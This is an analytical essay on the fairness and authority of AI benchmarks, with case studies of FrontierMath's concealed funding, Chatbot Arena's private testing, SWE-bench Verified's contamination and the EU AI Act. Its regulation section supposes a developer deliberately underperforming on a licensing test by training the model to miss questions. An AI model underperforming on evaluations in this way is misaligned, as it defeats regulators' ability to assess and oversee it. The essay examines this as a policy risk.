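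This limits what expert adoption can show. A language researcher is a better judge than Hana of whether a test's answers are correct, but not of how much Amharic should matter. According to Matthew Brown's review of *Science in a Democratic Society*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks people should often defer to scientists but that nobody is an expert on value judgements. A thousand independent adoptions could make it almost certain that a test measures English comprehension well, but they would not show whether English comprehension should stand for language as a whole.

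Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li hold that once people have decided what to test and how to validate it, the results should depend only on what is true. For example, a benchmark's maker may add Amharic because its speakers' interests count, but should not raise a model's Amharic score because the developer has good intentions.

### Four faces of oppression

Branford and Kraft make the stronger claim that benchmarking helps to oppress some of the people it affects. They use "oppression" in Young's sense, in which it can come from rules and habits that well-meaning people follow in their ordinary work, if these stop a group from developing and using its abilities. Young describes five "faces" of oppression, and Branford and Kraft find four of them in benchmarking: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. They connect the fifth, violence, to benchmarks only indirectly.

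Young defines exploitation as a steady transfer of the results of one group's work to another. She starts from Marx's attempt to explain how owners can dominate workers who freely sign their contracts. So an annotator who freely signed her contract may still be exploited by her employer. Branford and Kraft extend the idea to researchers, because many laboratories improve methods on a shared test while rich companies are best placed to turn those improvements into products and publicity. They consider the objection that anyone can use or make a benchmark, and reply that a small laboratory still can't take advantage of the results on the same scale. But the same is true of most published science; drug companies, for example, profit from university biology. The complaint is stronger where the companies that gain the most also help write the tests, as some do.

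Marginalisation means shutting people out of useful and recognized work. It can happen to researchers who work on languages that the main benchmarks omit, to those who study an AI system's harms by talking to the people it affects, and to laboratories that can't afford the computing power to compete. Branford and Kraft respond to the objection that advanced research is simply expensive by calling this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the current benchmarks embody a narrow idea of what counts as an advance. Their reply is convincing for a cheap method that works well in Amharic, but less so for questions that researchers can study only by training very large models, which would be expensive however the field measured progress.

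Branford and Kraft use "powerlessness" to mean taking part without any authority over the terms of participation. Users have to take rankings on trust because they can't check how the rankings were produced. Annotators work under supervision and follow strict instructions, so their labels tend to reflect the client's views more than their own. Researchers compete under rules that other people wrote.

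Cultural imperialism occurs when a dominant group's outlook passes for the neutral one. Branford and Kraft cite a study of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had disproportionately many questions about men or Western places. A model could do well on one of these tests of world knowledge while knowing mainly about the West. *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (Deshmukh, 2026) gives a similar example from India, where models reproduce stereotypes about caste and religion that Western fairness tests are bad at detecting. A company could honestly report that its model had passed a fairness test even if the model gave an Indian user an answer that insults her caste.

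Annotators and speakers of neglected languages have a much better claim to be oppressed than a well-paid researcher who has to report a score he thinks worthless, though his complaint is fair. Branford and Kraft admit that AI researchers look like the professionals whom Young contrasts with the powerless, but argue that they still have little say in the norms that govern their careers. Young's description of the powerless makes it hard to count researchers among them. Her powerless people take orders, rarely give them, and have little chance to use skill or judgement at work, whereas Daniel chooses his own research problem and may supervise annotators himself. Exploitation might describe his case better, since Young thinks that professionals' work also enriches the owners of companies.

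Branford and Kraft also doubt that AI systems are as capable as benchmark scores suggest, but their argument about injustice does not depend on this doubt. If anything, the argument is stronger when models are very capable, because Hana then misses out on more by having a poor one.

### Could anyone change it?

If most people in the field mean well, it is hard to say who should put things right. Branford and Kraft answer with three categories from the political theorist Maeve McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024). A structural injustice is "pure" if nobody intended it, could foresee it or can remedy it. It is "avoidable" if people could foresee it and somebody could remedy it but fails to. It is "deliberate" if powerful people keep it going because they benefit.

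Young's standard example was Sandy, a single mother in an affluent society who is close to losing her home although nobody has done anything wrong. Young thought many people's ordinary decisions had combined to put her in that position. McKeown considers this kind of injustice avoidable, because governments and landlords could do something about it. Between 2005 and 2008, for example, a legal-aid programme in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86% of its cases. McKeown's example of deliberate injustice is sweatshops, because clothing companies lobby to keep labour cheap.

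Branford and Kraft see some signs of pure injustice in benchmarking, since no single person or company created the competition for high scores. They still classify it as avoidable injustice, because its harms are now well known and the leading companies have enough influence to change it. A developer could, for instance, publish its results in 50 languages every time it announced a model, but if it did so alone, it would be publicizing its worst scores while its rivals did not publish theirs. McKeown allows for such disadvantages. She thinks social structures reward some choices without forcing anyone to make them, and that the powerful can more easily bear the disadvantages of choosing differently.

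Her account of power, taken from Thomas Wartenberg, suggests who else could act. A teacher's grades give her power over a student only because parents, universities and employers take them seriously. A benchmark maker's power likewise depends on reviewers, customers and journalists. An Ethiopian health ministry that refused to buy any chatbot without Amharic test results might do more for Hana than the maker of an English benchmark could.

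Bufacchi objects that McKeown takes the meaning of "injustice" for granted. McKeown does say that social structures are unjust when they result in the oppression or domination of social groups, but this returns to Young's account. Calling benchmarking avoidable helps identify who should act only if benchmarking is unjust, which depends on how well the four faces of oppression fit. They fit the situation of Amharic speakers fairly well, provided that benchmarks are part of the reason models serve them badly.

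### Do benchmarks cause the neglect?

A company may neglect Amharic because it expects few paying customers, or because there is little Amharic text to train on. In that case, a benchmark that leaves Amharic out merely reflects the company's priorities, and adding Amharic would achieve little. Branford and Kraft do not rule this out. They write that benchmarks for less represented languages would get more attention if the field considered those languages central to AI innovation, which suggests that benchmarks follow priorities. One could test whether being included in a benchmark makes a difference by comparing how much models improved in languages that a popular benchmark added with how much they improved in similar languages it left out. Branford and Kraft make no such comparison.

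Tests seem to influence developers independently of customer demand. In the $1 million example, a weight of 5% changed the developer's decision even though its customers stayed the same. A ranking can also misrepresent what people want. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can compare models' answers and vote for the better one. In a sample of 600 conversations that *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) treats as representative of the site, 76.3% were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared in only one conversation. These figures don't measure demand, because not every internet user would pay for a chatbot, but a company that relied on the Arena ranking would learn almost nothing about what Arabic speakers prefer.

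Benchmarks probably worsen the neglect of some languages, though that neglect has other main causes. The people who make and report benchmarks are more clearly responsible for hiding it. Low demand might explain why a model is bad at Amharic, but it doesn't excuse presenting an English test as a test of language in general.

### Whose interests should count

Science affects people who never agreed to it. If researchers needed the consent of everyone their work might affect, any one person could veto a malaria vaccine. Hana's lack of consent therefore does not by itself show that anyone has wronged her. But because she did not consent, a benchmark's defenders have to justify its effects on her in some other way, most obviously by showing that somebody gave her interests due weight.

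Branford and Kraft recommend Kitcher's ideal of "well-ordered science" as a standard for this. According to Irzık and Kurtulmus in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, Kitcher's original complaint was that scientists and the "paymasters" who fund them decide what to study and tend to neglect the interests of less privileged groups. Kitcher considers science well ordered if it pursues the ends that people would agree on in an ideal conversation. As Matthew Brown describes it, this conversation includes all human beings, present and future, who engage fully with one another and aim at a serious equality of opportunity for everyone to have a worthwhile life.

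According to Richardson, Kitcher rejects both a science that answers only to its own standards and the "vulgar democracy" of putting research to a majority vote of people who have learned nothing about the subject. Chatbot Arena shows one problem with voting. Anyone may take part, but if three-quarters of the conversations are in English, Amharic speakers will have hardly any influence on the result.

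Participants in an ideal conversation would probably not give every language equal weight either, since they would know that data costs money and that a new test can't cover every language at first. Hana might accept an English benchmark that was clearly labeled as English-only, especially if methods researchers developed on it later worked in Amharic. She would have much less reason to accept it as the field's permanent measure of progress in language.

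Kitcher's critics object that nobody can hold this conversation, so nobody knows how it would end. Irzık and Kurtulmus concede the point. It also matters in practice, because a benchmark's maker could easily persuade herself that humanity would have approved the test she had already planned. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, goes further, arguing that neither the traditional arguments for democracy nor Kitcher's own give us any reason to adopt the ideal. Brown adds that Kitcher seems content to let an elite decide, as long as its conclusions come close to the ideal ones. John Dewey, whose view of democracy influenced Kitcher's, would have preferred that people actually take part.

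Kitcher proposes a way to approximate the ideal, based on James Fishkin's deliberative polling. A representative group of citizens hears the scientific consensus on an issue, then the challenges to it, then the scientists' replies, and keeps asking questions until it has resolved its doubts. Irzık and Kurtulmus think the scientists should also learn from the citizens, because lay people sometimes know things experts don't. A benchmark's maker could do something similar with nurses, farmers and teachers in Ethiopia, explaining what a test costs and what it can measure, and asking them which tasks matter to them and which mistakes are dangerous. Hana would presumably care more about drug doses than about sorting texts by topic.

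Branford and Kraft want communities to lead such projects so that the people who do the work also benefit from it. They cite critics of open voting platforms like Chatbot Arena, who complain that companies use volunteers' judgements to improve their own products and give the volunteers no way to discuss or dispute the terms.

A few dozen Ethiopians could not consent for Hana any more than the researchers could, but they would be far more likely to notice what the researchers had overlooked. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li suggest documenting the values behind the choice of tasks, which is easier and which any benchmark maker could do now. A clear statement that a test covers only English would not improve Hana's chatbot, but it might persuade her hospital to keep the interpreter.

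## How can a benchmark's maker lose the authority that adoption gave it?

People who willingly adopted a benchmark can later have good reason to stop accepting its results. They adopted it because they believed, for example, that no competitor had seen the answers or that every company could enter on the same terms. If the maker knew that one of these beliefs was false and said nothing, their adoption no longer gives the maker the authority it seemed to give.

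If an expert adopts a test because she wrongly believes its questions are secret, her choice is poor evidence that the test is good. If she also signed an entry form, her consent may be invalid because the maker hid the fact that the questions weren't secret. The test is still useful as a common standard, because her colleagues continue to report scores on it. A benchmark can therefore lose much of its claim to authority without losing any users.

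A benchmark's maker can also lose authority by treating laboratories unequally, even if nobody lies. Duties of fair play depend on everyone accepting roughly the same limits, so a laboratory that gets one attempt has little reason to defer to a ranking in which its rival gets 27.

A maker can still keep some things private, such as its staff's salaries. It owes people only the facts that would have changed a reasonable person's decision to use the test, help write it or believe its results.

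### FrontierMath

In November 2024, the nonprofit research group Epoch AI published a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of new problems, developed with more than 60 mathematicians, that would typically take a specialist hours or days. None of the six models tested solved more than 2% of them. Because the problems were unpublished, a model could not have learned the answers from the internet.

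On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, a revised version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. As Fortune (2025) reported a month later, OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told its maker, Epoch, not to disclose the funding until o3 was announced.

The news spread because a contractor for Epoch complained in a post on the internet forum LessWrong, titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to the post, many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email one another about the problems in case the questions leaked. Meanwhile, OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions.

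Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply to the post. He said that the contract had "specifically prevented us from disclosing" the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later said that the contract had allowed Epoch to tell contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work, but that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could mention a company but not name it. Epoch told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, though in that case it could have told all of them.

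Epoch also explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI would have the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back so that it could test models independently, but Epoch was still finalizing that set in January. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch had not yet verified o3's score, although he believed it. So for at least a month, the public had to rely on OpenAI's own report of the score.

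OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems. One contributor doubted that a written promise would be much better, since nobody outside the company could check whether OpenAI kept it. A company can also benefit from a test without training on it. If its researchers can run the problems whenever they like, they can try many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. Some people in the discussion thought this was the real betrayal, because mathematicians who hoped to warn the world about dangerous AI might have helped a company build it faster.

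Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* provides some later evidence about whether access to the solutions inflated OpenAI's scores. It compares the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with those whose solutions it lacked. On the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because the second group in the easier tiers contained only 53 problems. The margin of error on the ten-point gap is therefore about 15 points, so a moderate advantage could easily go unnoticed.

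When Epoch publishes such results, it now states exactly what access OpenAI has. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its larger donors and its work for AI companies, and commits Epoch to disclosing any industry sponsorship or access to data. It also shows that in 2026 Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors, worked with Epoch to evaluate a mathematics system on FrontierMath. Because DeepMind knew about OpenAI's access by then, its choice is better evidence for the benchmark than that of anyone who adopted it in the first six weeks.

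### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, turns those votes into scores on a scale like the one for chess players. If two models have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the chance that voters prefer A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}.$$

A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it 64% of the time. The scores matter a great deal to the companies. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by them.

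In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused the organizers of favouring a few large companies. They analysed about 2 million votes and 243 models and found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model, then published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

The best of many scores is usually partly due to luck. If Meta had entered 27 identical copies of one model, and chance moved each copy's score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the model's true strength. A developer that entered only one copy would, on average, gain nothing from chance.

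Singh and colleagues also found that the large companies received more conversation data from the site. Google received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Developers can train their models on this data. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test built from Arena questions. The organizers had also quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, though they officially listed only 47 as retired.

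Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which enters its models in the Arena. They disclosed this and said the study began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals.

LMArena disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the paper's claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation whose key number was arbitrary. LMArena estimated that a developer that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would fade as new people voted. An 11-point lead means winning just under 52% of the time. LMArena also pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the training experiment did not show how much a developer would gain with human voters.

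LMArena's estimate is probably closer to the truth for a model that has been on the site for months. But a company advertises its score on launch day, when luck makes the most difference. In one example, the same model received scores of 1069 and 1054 in separate entries. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference could be due to chance. That is correct, but a developer that keeps the best of many scores benefits from such chance differences.

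One disagreement is mostly about which models count as "open". LMArena objected that open models had a share of 40.9%, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues reported 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, which together make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

The dispute over equal treatment is harder to settle. LMArena said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had done no private testing until they began entering private versions for their study. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy did not make this clear. If only some developers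 knew they could do this, they did not all have an equal opportunity.

LMArena agreed to mark retired models. It also said it would label a new model's score provisional until 2,000 more people had voted, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. A developer that tested exactly ten would avoid the label, even though the best of ten identical copies would gain about 15 points in the example above. LMArena did not accept the paper's main recommendation, which was to publish every score, including those of versions a company never releases.

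Meta's conduct raised a separate problem. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, as saying in an interview that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Customers who saw the scores together would have assumed they all came from one model. Branford and Kraft call the practice an admitted manipulation, although a former employee's remark is not quite an admission by the company. If LeCun is right, Meta misled people in a way that the Arena's voters could not have detected. The Arena's organizers bear some responsibility too, though less than Meta, because nothing guaranteed that a model on the leaderboard was the version available to the public, as Singh and colleagues note.

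Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started the Arena as an academic project, and it is now a company. A profile by Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, describes its product as a way for organizations to see how models perform in practice. The company therefore has a strong reason to keep the ranking credible. If the developers it ranks are also its customers, it also has a reason to please them, and its users should know how much each developer pays.

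### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems in the code of open-source software projects. A fix counts if it passes a set of hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable test that would also help the company track whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous. Developers soon routinely reported their scores on it when they released new models.

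OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company investigated what models were still getting wrong. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One hidden test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

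About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so once the best models reached 80.9%, the test could measure very little further improvement.

Some models could pass the faulty problems anyway, because their training data included the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included information from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions.

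All of this can happen without misconduct. Developers train their models on public code, which is also where the benchmark's problems came from. OpenAI tried to remove the faulty tests in 2024 but missed many of them.

OpenAI published examples that anyone could check, and it included its own model among those that had seen the answers. Its word alone would not be enough, because a developer may want to abandon a test on which its competitors are doing well. Epoch AI still shows results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

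OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and urged other developers to switch. OpenAI had helped create the old standard but had no power to withdraw it, since its competitors could keep reporting scores on it for as long as customers wanted to see them.

### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize faced a different problem in November 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on its ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both of ARC Prize's figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

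The choice of setup therefore affects which company seems to be ahead. On the standard setup, Anthropic's model leads by almost nine points. Someone who compared its 79% with OpenAI's 100% would conclude that OpenAI's model was ahead, but those scores effectively come from two different tests.

Each setup has a reasonable purpose. Companies that buy OpenAI's model can use its memory features, so the higher score may better reflect the performance they would get. A researcher who wants to separate the model from the software around it also needs the standard setup, though removing a model's notes may lower one company's score more than another's.

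OpenAI shouldn't decide which score counts, because it benefits from the answer. ARC Prize has a better claim to decide, because companies enter its competition under its rules, but that claim covers only general rules announced before it sees the results. ARC Prize could let every developer adapt the setup, under the same limits on cost and outside help, or it could use only the standard setup for its main ranking. Either rule would be fair, but it would be unfair to let one company use an adapted setup and rank its result against competitors who didn't have that option.

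ARC Prize makes a puzzle test, and its authority doesn't extend to deciding what buyers should find useful. If a hospital wants to know how a model performs with all its memory features, ARC Prize has no standing to call that the wrong question.

ARC Prize at least reported both results, so anyone can see that the setup made a difference of about 30 points. Readers knew less in an earlier case with FrontierMath. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported a score of 32% for its o3-mini model, but Epoch's own tests gave a different result. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software or more computing power, and admitted that it did not fully know how OpenAI had run the test.

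### Which of these faults wrong anyone?

A test can become useless without anyone having done wrong. FrontierMath's later history is a good example. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated from a sample that about 1 in 20 problems contained errors. In May 2026, before it had any corrected scores to publish, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark.

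These errors may well have distorted scores more than OpenAI's access did. But they were honest mistakes that Epoch disclosed, so users had reason to distrust the old scores but not Epoch itself. The secret agreement with OpenAI did give them reason to distrust Epoch, even if it didn't change any scores.

The same is true when a test stops working because models have seen the answers. Epoch AI has warned users of one of its newer public benchmarks that it expects solutions to the problems to be published, sometimes widely, and eventually to enter training data. Someone who adopts the benchmark after reading this has no grounds for complaint when it happens. But a maker would wrong its users if it learned that the test no longer worked and kept promoting it, because they would still be relying on a claim the maker knew was false.

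Conflicts of interest are not always wrong. A company that pays for a test has a reason to want a particular result, but so does a scientist who hopes to confirm her own theory. If users know about the interest, they can look for signs of bias or wait for someone else to repeat the measurement. Concealing it takes that choice away. In the case of FrontierMath, the mathematicians who wrote its problems have the strongest complaint, because some of them might have refused had they known they were writing for OpenAI. Readers who thought the 25% score came from an independent test also have a complaint, though most of them lost less.

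Disclosure does less to fix unequal access. It is now public that OpenAI has most of the original FrontierMath problems, but its competitors still can't run experiments on them. They could refuse to use the benchmark, but by then their customers may expect a score. The Arena's organizers partly answer a similar complaint about data by saying that they show the best models more often because voters prefer them. This would explain why a strong model appears more often than a weak one, but not why a developer should be able to hide its disappointing scores.

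The Arena's voters also have a claim. They gave their time to what looked like a public project, and each vote produced data that some companies could use far more than others. Many might have voted anyway, because they got free use of the best models, but they needed to know how the site shared the benefits to make that decision for themselves.

Discretion over test conditions is the hardest fault to classify, because every maker has to decide such things as how long a model may run and what to do when its software crashes. These decisions wrong a competitor if the maker uses them to favour someone else or changes the rule after seeing who would win. Otherwise, a bad decision just makes the test less informative, as an exam is when it is too short.

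### Can makers do without the companies?

Epoch's defenders can say that FrontierMath might not exist without OpenAI, because expert problems are expensive. One person in the LessWrong discussion estimated from job advertisements that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which also contributed technical expertise. SWE-bench Verified must also have been expensive, since three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, for more than 5,000 reviews in total. A university group would have struggled to pay for that, or for the later audit that found the remaining faults.

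Companies already do much of the work of making benchmarks. Baack and colleagues studied the benchmarks that developers mentioned in their 2025 announcements and found that 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors worked in industry, compared with 39.0% in academia. If the field rejected every benchmark with industry authors, it would have to give up many of the ones it uses.

Private testing has a reasonable purpose too. A developer may want to know how people react to an unfinished model without revealing its plans, and voters can help it find the best version. Singh and colleagues accept this, but they object to developers privately choosing which scores to publish. They would allow a developer to test a few versions at a time, such as three, as long as every result eventually became public.

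Epoch's need for money doesn't explain why it had to keep the money secret. OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to an unreleased model, and Epoch asked for permission to disclose the partnership before the launch. But even if the funding required a short period of secrecy, Epoch could have delayed the launch, or told the mathematicians that an AI company would receive their work. Besiroglu conceded that Epoch should have made transparency with the mathematicians a non-negotiable part of the agreement.

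Epoch's next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, shows that other arrangements are possible. It consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, paid for the pilot. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns the benchmark, and any company may buy access to the programs that check the answers. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch promises to offer this access to every buyer on the same terms, with no exclusive deals.

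By July 2026 only OpenAI had bought access, so it may have much the same practical advantage as before, but its competitors could now buy the same access. That probably removes most of the unfairness for Google or Anthropic. A university group that can't afford the fee is still at a disadvantage.

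## Can voluntary adoption justify giving an evaluation a role in law or public policy?

A university group that can't afford access to a benchmark can leave it out of its papers, and a company that distrusts the benchmark's maker can leave it out of its announcements. Both may lose that option once a regulator relies on the score.

Suppose a government notices how many researchers use the reasoning benchmark that Ruth entered, and decides that any model scoring above 80% needs a licence. Ruth agreed to let the benchmark's maker rank her model and publish the result, but not to let officials keep the model off the market because of its score. A company founded last month has agreed to nothing. The government's right to demand a licence has to come from its own lawmaking. Governments require drug companies to run expensive trials on the same basis, without asking whether the companies would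 have chosen to.

The early adopters still give the government useful experience. After a few years, researchers know which questions are faulty and roughly how scores relate to other abilities. But they learned this while everyone wanted a high score. A developer whose model is close to 80% now wants a low score, and might get it by training the model to miss a few questions or by testing it without its usual tools. A good record in competition is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark would work as a licensing test.

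The government also has to decide what happens when the maker revises the test. US federal agencies that write an outside publication into a regulation may adopt only a particular edition, so later revisions have no legal force until the agency approves them. This stops private bodies from changing the law, but AI benchmarks become outdated quickly. A 2024 law might have treated any model scoring above 90% on SWE-bench Verified as dangerously autonomous and required its developer to get a licence. Some of the benchmark's problems were faulty, so a model could have solved every sound problem, scored only about 84% and not been covered. If the law had instead referred to "the current version", the maker could have changed which companies needed a licence by replacing a few questions.

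### Evaluations as standards

Governments often rely on standards for technical subjects such as food safety and medical devices. Most standards are voluntary, though laws and courts may refer to them. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that companies and officials now talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards, and that this gives the evaluations legitimacy they have not earned.

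They use "standard" to mean an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognized professional body usually approves. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has strict voting procedures, rules for balancing participants' interests, and a process for handling opposing views. A draft international standard passes only if two-thirds of the national members on the committee support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

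The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical rules of the internet, makes decisions by "rough consensus" instead of formal votes. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that a group reaches rough consensus by answering every objection, though it need not accept them all. A hundred people in favour may fall short of it if nobody has answered a sound objection from five others. By contrast, a thousand laboratories can adopt a benchmark with a serious fault and report their scores on it, and neither they nor its maker has to answer the person who pointed out the fault.

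In other industries, people normally agree on a standard and then test whether products meet it. Abdu and Jacobs say that in AI the evaluations come first and end up replacing the standard. For example, a company might publish a test of election misinformation before anyone has agreed what an AI system should be allowed to say about candidates. Scores on the test would then seem to settle a political question that nobody had discussed.

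Abdu and Jacobs think the comparison with standards makes evaluations look neutral, their designers look like experts, and the results seem to hold for everyone. It also helps companies present themselves as authorities on whatever they test. OpenAI has described itself as a leader in safety, citing its work on child protection, bias and elections. Being good at building language models doesn't make anyone an expert on child protection. Abdu and Jacobs want people with that expertise, and people affected by the systems, to help decide what the tests should measure.

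Abdu and Jacobs also cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with the testing of cars and aeroplanes. He asked for money for measurement so that later rules would work. Abdu and Jacobs see this as a way to delay regulation and keep technical experts, many of whom work in industry, at the centre of it. But Amodei could be right about the science whatever his motives. Immature tests are a good reason not to write a particular score into law, but a poor reason to have no law, since a legislature can require companies to report accidents or protect whistleblowers without any benchmark.

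ARC Prize is unusually open about its political aims. Its statement on the White House's AI Action Plan (ARC Prize Foundation, 2025) called benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers" and warned that a Chinese-led system of benchmarks could disadvantage American companies. A few months earlier, its *Benchmarks Matter* had told the government that model evaluation shapes investment, government purchasing and trade policy. It asked for a federal benchmarking centre, support for independent evaluators and American leadership on global standards.

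ARC Prize Foundation says the plan included all three of its requests. The plan is not a law and does not require anyone to use ARC Prize's puzzles. Others may have made the same requests, so it is hard to know how much influence ARC Prize had. Still, a benchmark maker was asking the government to give benchmarks a larger role, and researchers did not take a position on American trade policy by downloading its puzzles.

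Abdu and Jacobs show how companies and officials talk, but don't show that any official mistook an evaluation for a standard. They also admit that standards bodies have problems. From about the 1980s, small groups of companies began writing standards together without the wider discussion, which was faster but served fewer interests. Large companies may also push for complicated standards that their smaller competitors can't afford to meet.

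Abdu and Jacobs recommend that governments first use a process that represents the public to decide what a system ought to do, and only then use evaluations to check whether the system does it. They do not think making evaluations more like standards would be enough.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, partly follows this order. It imposes many duties to test AI but names no specific benchmark.

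Some duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 9 requires developers to test these systems before selling them, using metrics and thresholds they set in advance to suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires them to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. The European Commission, which proposes and helps enforce EU law, must also encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring accuracy.

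European standards bodies are supposed to specify how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Regulators presume that a developer who follows one of these harmonised standards meets the requirements it covers. According to the Act's preamble, this work should balance different interests, including those of small companies and consumer groups. Such a process gives a standard a much better claim to public authority than a large number of downloads would.

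It is also slow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, partly because the standards were late. Most had been due to apply in August 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A job applicant whom a badly tested program rejects in the meantime can't rely on these rules, which is a drawback of having lawmakers wait for a proper standard.

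Since August 2025, *Article 55* has also required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to evaluate any that pose a "systemic risk" to the EU. They must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers still have a lot of freedom to choose the tests.

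Benchmarks can also help determine which models must meet these duties. *Article 51* covers any model with "high-impact capabilities", which the Commission may judge using "indicators and benchmarks". A model is presumed to have these capabilities if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, unless its developer shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmarks, model size, data and number of users. The Act's preamble says the benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's abilities and risks, and that officials should consult scientists, industry and civil society.

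A study for the Commission's research centre shows how a freely chosen benchmark could become part of this decision. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining scores from a diverse set of existing benchmarks, using a statistical method called principal components analysis. In its simplest form, the method gives each model $i$ an overall score

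$$g_i = w_1 z_{i1} + w_2 z_{i2} + \dots + w_k z_{ik},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is how far the model is above or below average on benchmark $j$, and the weights $w_j$ are those that spread the models out most. The Commission could then treat a model as high-impact if its overall score is close to those of the most advanced models.

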